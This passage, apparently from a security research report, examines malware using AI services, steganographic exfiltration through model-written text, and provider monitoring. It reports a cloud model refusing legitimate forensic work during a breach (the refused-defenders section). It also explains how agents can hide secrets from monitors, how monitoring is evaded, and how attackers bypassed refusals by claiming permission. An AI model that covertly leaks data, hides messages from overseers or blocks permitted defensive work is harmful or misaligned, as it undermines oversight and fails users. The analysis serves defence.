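| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,400 | 1,411 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2,400 | 1,270 (53%) |

So commercial models can pass short messages this way without special access. But some of the recovered messages were poorly hidden, because the encoded phrase appeared in the text as a string of odd characters that a filter or an alert reader could catch. Tailor and colleagues also caution that their monitoring results depend on who is watching and which ordinary texts are used for comparison.

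The recovery rates may be too optimistic for passwords. The hidden phrases were made of real words, such as "media molds us". When the researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini returned the new version only four times. It returned the original phrase, which was no longer in the text, 44 times, probably because it had reconstructed something plausible from partial evidence. A random password can't be reconstructed this way, and one wrong character makes it useless.

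A text can contain a hidden phrase even when a model fails to recover it. A checking program found 168 hidden phrases that the models had missed. In 706 texts, it found the phrase in a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified, and 675 of those texts came from Gemini. A defender who searches only for the pattern described in a captured prompt could easily miss a phrase hidden in a different one.

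*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes an earlier method for models that customers can reach only through an API. The method relies on a secret arrangement of keywords instead of the model's probabilities. This is further evidence that customers can practically hide messages without controlling the sampling, though they lose the guarantee of perfect hiding.

Hiding messages through a hijacked agent has a further weakness, because the attacker has to explain the encoding rule to the agent, normally in the planted web page or document. Anyone who finds that text learns the rule and can probably decode the messages. The attacker therefore lacks the protection that Alice and Bob rely on, which is a key the warden doesn't have.

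### Models that an attacker has altered

An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need to plant instructions each time. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to take a secret from the user's prompt and hide it in their answers, at one bit per token. The answers encoded the exact secret in 19% to 43% of cases, depending on the model. Text quality stayed within the range that normal retraining produces, so they argue that standard tests on the text may not be enough to detect the hidden secrets.

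They instead used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal calculations. The probes recovered secrets much more accurately from the altered models than from the originals. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports a similar test on five open-weight models, with each probe's threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate. Two types of probe each missed at least one of the first set of altered models, but together they caught all five.

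This check is promising for a company that downloads a model from an unknown source and runs it on its own machines, but a company that rents a model can't use it because only the provider can see the model's internals.

### How much one reply can carry

Yan and Murawaki's rates make it possible to estimate the most that a perfectly hidden message could hold. The limit is the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is:

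maximum hidden bits ≈ number of tokens × entropy per token

When a model is almost certain of the next word, there is no real choice of words in which to hide data. Llama-2-7b, the most capable of the three models, was also the most predictable and carried the least hidden data, at 3.57 bits per token. Newer models may well carry less, but confirming that would require measuring them.

At that rate, a 500-token reply (a little under 400 English words) could carry 500 × 3.57 = 1,785 bits, or about 223 bytes.

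| Stolen data | Size | 500-token replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random 16-character password | 105 bits | One, using about 30 tokens |
| 10,000 customer records of 100 bytes each | 8 million bits | About 4,500 |
| Database of one gigabyte | 8 billion bits | About 4.5 million |

The password fits in a couple of sentences, but sending the database at one reply per second would take 52 days. Compression would shorten this, and GPT-2's higher rate would cut it by about 40%, but neither would make this a sensible way to steal a database.

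Models that are only instructed to hide a message can probably carry far less data, since Tailor and colleagues' models often failed with a phrase of a few words. Even Westphal and colleagues' altered models would need 106 tokens to carry the password, because they hide one bit per token.

### Whether any malware has used it

None of the published analyses of SesameOp, LAMEHUG, CLOSEDQUORUM, NIK C2 or VOLTA describes a message hidden in model-written text. SesameOp and NIK C2 used encryption, LAMEHUG and VOLTA sent their models readable requests, and the trojan that Akamai found sent encoded data.

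These attackers had little to gain from steganography, because hiding a message in prose helps only if somebody reads the prose. They could also have sent much less data that way. Rehberger's attack on Claude could upload files of up to 30 megabytes. Sending a 30-megabyte file as hidden text at Llama-2's rate would take about 134,000 replies.

The perfectly secure methods would also make an implant easier to find. To decode a message, the implant needs the same model as the sender, set up exactly the same way. A language model takes up a lot of space on a victim's server, and running it uses noticeable computing power. When the University of Oxford announced the 2022 result, it warned that someone might find the steganography app on a user's phone. Investigators found GRIDTIDE and SesameOp in much the same way.

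Hiding messages in text makes most sense for an attacker who has hijacked an agent and wants to steal something small, such as a password. The agent already has a model, its owner expects it to write prose, and a password fits easily into a routine update. A company that has blocked simpler ways to send data out should take this possibility seriously, but letting agents open any web address is a more urgent problem.

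### Rewriting, shortening and testing

The mathematics keeps Alice's hidden messages safe only if the warden reads her letters without editing them. Censors understood this long before computers. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "Is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording was a code.

Paraphrasing does the same to an agent's messages. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*. They hid identifiers in documents in four ways and could recover none of the identifiers after a language model had rewritten the documents. Metere hadn't measured the effect of such rewriting, so this result fills part of that gap.

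This doesn't prove that paraphrasing removes every hidden message. All four methods relied on exact characters or exact words, which a rewrite is bound to change. An agent could instead hide a few bits in its choice of which facts to mention, and a faithful paraphrase would keep those. Rewriting is acceptable for a status update, but a customer who asked for exact contract wording or working code won't want another model's version.

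Limiting the format of an agent's answers is less elegant but easier to reason about. If an agent must answer with one of eight categories, each answer can carry at most 3 bits. Leaking the 105-bit password would then take 36 answers instead of part of one free-text answer. FIDES uses this idea for untrusted emails. A company can do the same wherever an agent's output feeds another program, and can limit the length of free text elsewhere. An attacker can still spread a secret over many answers, so the number of answers needs a limit too.

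Statistical detection is hard to recommend as the main defence. It can't detect messages hidden by a method proven to be perfectly secure, if that method is used under the right conditions. Real software may be less secure than the proof implies, and Tailor and colleagues cite work by Cao, Wang and Hu on detecting the traces that limited numerical precision leaves in supposedly secure methods. Models that hide messages by following instructions have no such proof, so they may be easier to catch. But a defender would need a good sample of the agent's normal writing and would still get false alarms.

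Watching the receiver may work better than inspecting the text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that a hidden message is useful only if it changes what somebody does. An agent that can decode a hidden hint will perform better than one that can't, even when the text shows no sign of the hint. The same applies to an implant, which has to act on its orders. A program that reads a bland paragraph and then opens a command shell is suspicious whatever the paragraph says. The method helps much less when the hidden message is a stolen password, because the receiver is on the attacker's side and the defender may see nothing until someone logs in.

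### Hidden marks that work for the defender

Raz and colleagues mainly wanted to use steganography against attackers. They proposed canary files, documents that carry a hidden identifier and sit among a company's real files. If malware or an employee sends one to an AI service, a filter checks the text before it reaches the model. The filter can run at the AI provider or on the company's proxy. If it finds a registered identifier, it can block the request and raise an alarm.

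The company can hide an identifier in an existing document by swapping or inserting characters that people don't notice. It can also have GPT-2 write a decoy that hides the identifier in its choice of words as well as in its characters. The researchers tested both methods on 100 files.

| What happened to the text | Marked document: identifier recovered | Decoy: identifier recovered |
|---|---|---|
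| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up of unusual characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The figures for marked documents depend on combining three kinds of mark. The paper's abstract says all the methods survive routine clean-up, but its detailed results show that two of the three failed completely when used alone. However, adding another kind of mark to the decoys cut recovery after deliberate removal from 97% to zero, because removing the added mark damaged the text that the word-based mark needed.

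False alarms should be extremely rare. The researchers found none in 800 checks of unmarked documents. That test is small, but the identifiers are cryptographic, and the researchers calculate that the chance of an accidental match is less than one in 10³¹. Few other detectors for AI traffic have a false-alarm rate close to this, because most flag unusual behaviour, which may not be malicious.

Checking the character marks took less than a millisecond, but decoding the word-based mark took about a fifth of a second, which could matter to a provider that handles millions of requests.

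In a final test, the researchers ran ransomware that queried a model at every stage of its attack. Without canaries, the attack finished in about three minutes. With a marked document in place, the proxy blocked it after 63 seconds, and with a decoy, after 113 seconds. In both cases, the proxy blocked the malware when it submitted the canary for analysis, before it had encrypted any files.

These results come from one run of each kind, under conditions that favored the defense. The malware chose files by name, and some decoys had names meant to attract it. It sent every request through the researchers' proxy and had no other model to try. VOLTA has two backup models, and real malware might use a provider that doesn't check for canaries. Malware that runs its own model would bypass the filter.

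Canaries would have helped against few of the recorded attacks. LAMEHUG sent stolen documents to the attackers' own servers, SesameOp encrypted its results, and VOLTA gives its model a profile of the victim instead of whole files. Canaries are better suited to NIK C2, whose operator can have an OpenAI model analyse stolen data. If that data included an unaltered canary and OpenAI ran the filter, the request would trigger an alarm even though it used the victim's own key.

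A company would also have to keep canaries away from its own AI tools. An approved assistant that searches every shared folder will eventually read one and set off the alarm. Metere's monitor could prevent a real alarm, because it removes invisible and look-alike characters from everything an agent sends. If a hijacked agent tried to leak a marked document, the monitor could erase the marks before the AI provider could find them.

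## What AI providers can see and stop

AI companies have records that the owner of a compromised network never sees. OpenAI shut down SesameOp's channel by disabling one account, and Google cut off every known GRIDTIDE implant without accessing any infected machines. In both cases, though, the first clue came from a victim's machine. Without such a clue, a provider's options depend on which records it keeps, how long it keeps them and whether anyone examines them.

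### What each kind of record could expose

| Record | Roles it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Stored messages, model as decision-maker | A stolen key leads to an innocent customer |
| API keys | Stored messages, model as decision-maker, hijacked agent that uploads to an attacker's account | Attackers can replace them |
| Source addresses | Stored messages, relay, model as decision-maker | Proxies and resellers hide the real source |
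| Prompts and answers | Relay, model as decision-maker, hijacked agent | There are none if no model runs |
| Stored files and messages | Stored messages, hijacked agent that uploads to an attacker's account | Encryption |
| Tool calls and fetched addresses | Relay, hijacked agent | Incomplete when the tool runs on the customer's machine |

An imitated AI service is missing from the table because its traffic never reaches the company it imitates.

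Account details can link a user to an attack. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of China-linked phishing, the attackers reportedly used the same email address to open a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages.

Source addresses help providers detect malware because an implant normally connects from the victim's own network. If a small account receives requests from a hospital in one country and a ministry in another, its owner is probably not an ordinary customer. This pattern doesn't appear when there is only one victim. The provider can also use the logged addresses to identify organisations to warn.

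A provider sees only part of what an agent does on a customer's machine. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Claude's shell and browser tools run in the customer's environment. Anthropic receives the command Claude wrote but doesn't carry the resulting network traffic. When Claude uses Anthropic's web fetch tool, Anthropic also knows the address Claude fetches.

### What the companies say they keep

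OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for every feature of its API. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days but may keep them longer to protect its services or other people from harm.

OpenAI keeps objects from the Assistants API on its servers for 30 days after a customer deletes them. If that rule already applied in July 2025, the commands that SesameOp had collected and deleted would have remained there for another month, and investigators could have decrypted them with the key in the implant.

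Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. By November it applied to six versions of Fable and Mythos, as listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Employees can't normally read this material. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. On its commercial products, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven.

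Anthropic has the rule because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that Claude accepts one. A classifier that checks each version separately and then discards it would miss the pattern.

Microsoft also keeps prompts for up to 30 days on Azure OpenAI, its own service for running OpenAI's models, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). The source is a Microsoft employee's answer on a company forum, so it is weaker and older evidence than a current policy. Singh adds that OpenAI has no access to this data, so if malware queried an OpenAI model through Azure, investigators would have to ask Microsoft for the prompts. Anthropic similarly leaves retained data with Amazon or Google when customers use Claude through those companies' clouds.

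Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and account closures as its main measures for Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that providers can look for the network addresses of services that pool many users' requests. Its May 2026 report doesn't say how long Google keeps prompts.

### What the companies have caught

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of banned accounts. It includes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found them. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify.

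OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks rather than accounts. It reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence campaigns. One network can contain many accounts, so the two figures are a poor guide to which company catches more.

Guru and colleagues recorded what people asked Claude to help with. They found that 69% of the accounts had sought help developing tools such as malware, while exfiltration made up only 2.8% of the recorded activity. Neither figure measures covert channels. An attacker who used Anthropic's storage the way SesameOp used OpenAI's would not ask Claude for help, so they might never appear in a study like this.

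Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in more detail the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They used Claude to search for passwords, break into systems and collect data, but moved the stolen data through ordinary routes such as consumer cloud storage and Telegram. None of the six routes that Anthropic lists is an AI service.

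The same report describes a real theft by prompt injection, whereas the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude were demonstrations. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The system disclosed the keys it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI companies. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty other AI companies within four days. Anthropic doesn't explain how the keys left the vendor's system, so we can't tell whether a list of approved domains would have prevented the theft.

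Anthropic banned accounts in these investigations, shared information with authorities and other companies, and contacted victims in the ShinyHunters case. Providers can also warn their own customers. A September 2026 Cisco Talos newsletter reports that Anthropic warned Claude users about infections with malware that copies saved passwords and login cookies. When the user is the victim, such a warning is more useful than a ban, because a new password won't help for long if the malware is still there.

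### Who noticed first

PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions about where to tap or swipe. ESET, an outside security company, identified it first, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google then disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets. The malware's operators can replace its Gemini keys through a separate C2 connection, so revoking one key would not have been enough to stop it. Google's Play Protect software also blocks known versions on the phones themselves.

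| Case | First known finder |
|---|---|
| GRIDTIDE | Mandiant, from an alert on a customer's server |
| SesameOp | Microsoft's incident responders |
| LAMEHUG / PROMPTSTEAL | Google's threat researchers and CERT-UA |
| PROMPTSPY | Malware analysts at ESET |
| CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA | Talos, by searching collections of files |
| NIK C2 | Malware analysts at Talos |
| Trojan imitating an AI API | Akamai's threat hunters, from a file on VirusTotal |
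| Keys stolen from an AI vendor | Anthropic |

Google appears in the LAMEHUG row as a security company, not as the model's provider. Joyce (2025) explains in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the malware reached its model through Hugging Face. Google therefore had no Gemini prompts to examine.

In the cases where malware used an AI service, no provider has publicly said that its own monitoring detected the activity first. The clearest success for a provider came in the theft from the AI vendor, where the attackers were using Claude to run much of the operation. This makes sense because AI companies have built their monitoring around what people ask models to do, so they have less reason to notice a program that stores text or asks a model an ordinary question.

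The table probably understates what providers detect. Security companies publish malware analyses partly to advertise their work, while an AI company that closes a suspicious account may never mention it. The provider may not know that the account was serving an implant. Google also reported PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, which both used Gemini, and its own records may have helped it do so.

Outside tips help providers find misuse even when it takes place in prompts they can read. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation. Providers find plenty of misuse on their own, but they evidently benefit from people who can see the parts of an operation that happen outside their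 services.

### What attackers' own prompt logs show

An AI provider's report describes the misuse that the provider caught. Talos instead collected logs from attackers' machines. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini's tools record prompts on the computers that run them, and some attackers had failed to protect those records.

These logs suggest that models' refusals stopped very little. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks, often just by claiming to have permission. One attacker gave up on a restricted model and completed the task with an unrestricted one. Another met resistance while preparing to flood websites with traffic, but the model had already helped build the tools. Talos saw the same weakness across different companies' products.

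Google has described a similar case, in which an attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a security competition and got useful help. According to Joyce, the attacker kept using that excuse for several weeks before Google disabled the accounts and strengthened its classifiers.

The Talos evidence has its own bias, because attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than most, and those who gave up after a refusal would leave fewer logs to find. Biasini's main findings also don't include a refusal rate. A log on the attacker's machine can't show everything the provider did. For example, the provider might have flagged the conversation, allowed it to continue and banned the account later.

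Even so, the logs are good evidence that a provider shouldn't rely on refusals. They are much weaker evidence about malware that calls an API directly, which doesn't need one of these programs and so wouldn't create the same logs.

### When the records run out

Thirty days of logs can cover only a small part of an espionage campaign. If malware used an AI account for five months before an analyst found it, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have records of only the last month. It could still close the account, but it might be unable to establish which organisations the malware had reached in the first four months.

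Longer retention for flagged conversations doesn't fully solve this, because the provider still deletes any evidence its classifiers missed. When a new kind of malware turns up, that is the evidence an investigator would most want.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Automated checks still run, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. Such checks are poorly suited to finding an implant that asks one harmless question a day.

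Even under zero-retention contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic keep files that customers deliberately store, because the feature wouldn't work otherwise. A channel that relies on stored messages would therefore leave data on the provider's servers. The provider would still have to look at that data, and encryption could hide its content.

An attacker is unlikely to get a zero-retention contract for a new account, since the provider has to approve it. Stealing a key from a company that already has such a contract would be easier.

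Anthropic's 30-day rule also doesn't cover most of the hacking it has reported. In the September report's cyber cases, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all of which fall outside the rule. Anthropic introduced the rule because Fable and Mythos could do more damage. That is a reasonable priority, but malware that needs only a simple command can use a less capable model.

### Stolen keys

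When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account, the payment details and much of the traffic belong to an honest customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist found the keys in publicly available software packages and switched between them, so that the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal ones. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the hacktivist's list suffered a break-in.

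ShinyHunters affiliates used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Anthropic says the keys these affiliates stole came from customers' systems, not its own.

NIK C2 can use a victim's OpenAI key in much the same way. Anthropic's report describes attackers who kept this up for weeks, even though Anthropic could inspect at least some of their prompts. A malware operator who sent only a few requests a day would be much harder to distinguish from the key's owner.

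Anthropic acknowledges that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Customers can help by replacing keys regularly and reporting break-ins to the provider. The provider can then search for other uses of the same key, if the records still exist.

### Resellers and replacement accounts

Some users buy access from a reseller that sends many people's requests through a pool of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a Chinese espionage group, used software that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The provider sees the pool's combined traffic, so one implant's regular check-ins would be hard to pick out.

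Banning accounts works slowly against an operator with a large pool of them. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. These operators were copying a model, not running malware, but someone running an implant could buy access from the same kind of reseller.

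Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This should deter some attackers, but GTG-50020 had already automated sign-ups, including identity checks, on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Identity checks also don't work on anonymous sessions, like those Check Point used in Copilot and Grok, unless the provider makes visitors sign in.

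A reseller may not provide the model it advertises. One criminal group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. A company whose staff use such a service could have its keys stolen and later find that Anthropic has linked its account to an attack by someone else.

### Models and services outside the provider's view

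An attacker can avoid all these records by downloading a model and running it on a private server. The company that released the model then receives no prompts and has no account to close. Joyce says that Google has no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools.

An attacker who uses a private model loses the main advantage of a trusted service, because the implant has to contact the attacker's own server or run the model on the victim's machine, where it is easier to notice. Private models therefore weaken limits on what attackers can ask more than limits on where they can hide their traffic.

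Attacks spread across several commercial providers are harder to follow. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. In a scam involving fake dating apps, the scammers used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for other work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and sent its findings to the other companies.

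That kind of sharing works best when the first company can pass on something specific, such as a network address or a domain, rather than just a warning of "possible malware". OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on Korean-language malware shows how such details can help. OpenAI's investigation found technical details that overlapped with a report from the security company Trellix on attacks against foreign embassies in South Korea. Trellix had seen the malware and the phishing, while OpenAI had seen the accounts asking for help with malware and C2.

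### Monitoring without reading

Many companies don't want an AI provider to keep their prompts, even for security. Law firms handle privileged documents, and banks have rules about who may see unpublished financial information. Letting another company store this material can also mean notifying clients and changing contracts. The Stack reported that Anthropic's 30-day rule had put off some business customers.

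OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by separating automated monitoring from human access. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's rule, but Anthropic announced a similar arrangement within weeks.

OpenAI's automated system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across a customer's prompts and answers, which stay in storage the customer controls. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI's employees can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system covers business and API customers but not personal ChatGPT plans.

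Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep data in the customer's own cloud. Automated checks cover a rolling period and look for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials. The customer's staff then investigate what the checks find. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including large American banks, while designing the system.

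Either system could work well against a thief using a customer's key. The customer can check the alert against its own machines' records, which the AI company doesn't have. If the requests came from a server that nobody had authorised to use AI, the customer could look for an implant there.

The arrangement can fail if the thief has broken into more than the AI account. In one attack that Anthropic investigated, ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. An intruder with that much control might be able to delete the stored prompts or read the alerts. Customers would be wise to keep both where their ordinary cloud administrators can't change them.

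OpenAI also gives up information it could use. If Microsoft reported another case like SesameOp, OpenAI couldn't tell from a category and a severity score whether other customers had received the same encrypted messages or similar requests. OpenAI could run a new automated search, but might need the customers' help to understand the results.

Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offered some customers Fable without retaining their prompts. For those customers, it temporarily did less of the cross-request monitoring it had called necessary, though real-time classifiers still applied.

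### Wrongful bans and refused defenders

Closer monitoring would also flag honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and attackers are using 100 of them as covert channels. A detector that finds 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 90 attacker accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would lock out roughly 11 honest customers for each attacker.

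A human review or a request for more information would reduce that harm, but both take time. Under OpenAI's private system, a customer can appeal by sharing evidence that its activity was legitimate. This may be difficult for companies with strict confidentiality rules, because the evidence could be the prompts they wanted to keep private.

There is little public information about how often providers ban the wrong people. Anthropic publishes European transparency reports on enforcement and complaints, but these cover only certain features of its Claude website, so they wouldn't show how many companies had wrongly lost API access.

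AI models may refuse to help security researchers because their work can look like an attack. Cisco Talos reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. Attackers, however, can get help by lying about having permission, according to Talos's findings from their logs.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 switched to a less capable model for sensitive requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. That may be a small inconvenience for most customers. The share is probably much higher for a team that examines malware all day, so the overall figure doesn't show how much the switching disrupts that team's work.

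Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. This is better than loosening the rules for everyone, though attackers would have good reason to steal an approved account. Talos suggests that security teams also keep a less restricted model on their own systems in case a cloud model refuses. Either option needs preparation, because a company has little time during a breach to apply for approval or set up a new model.
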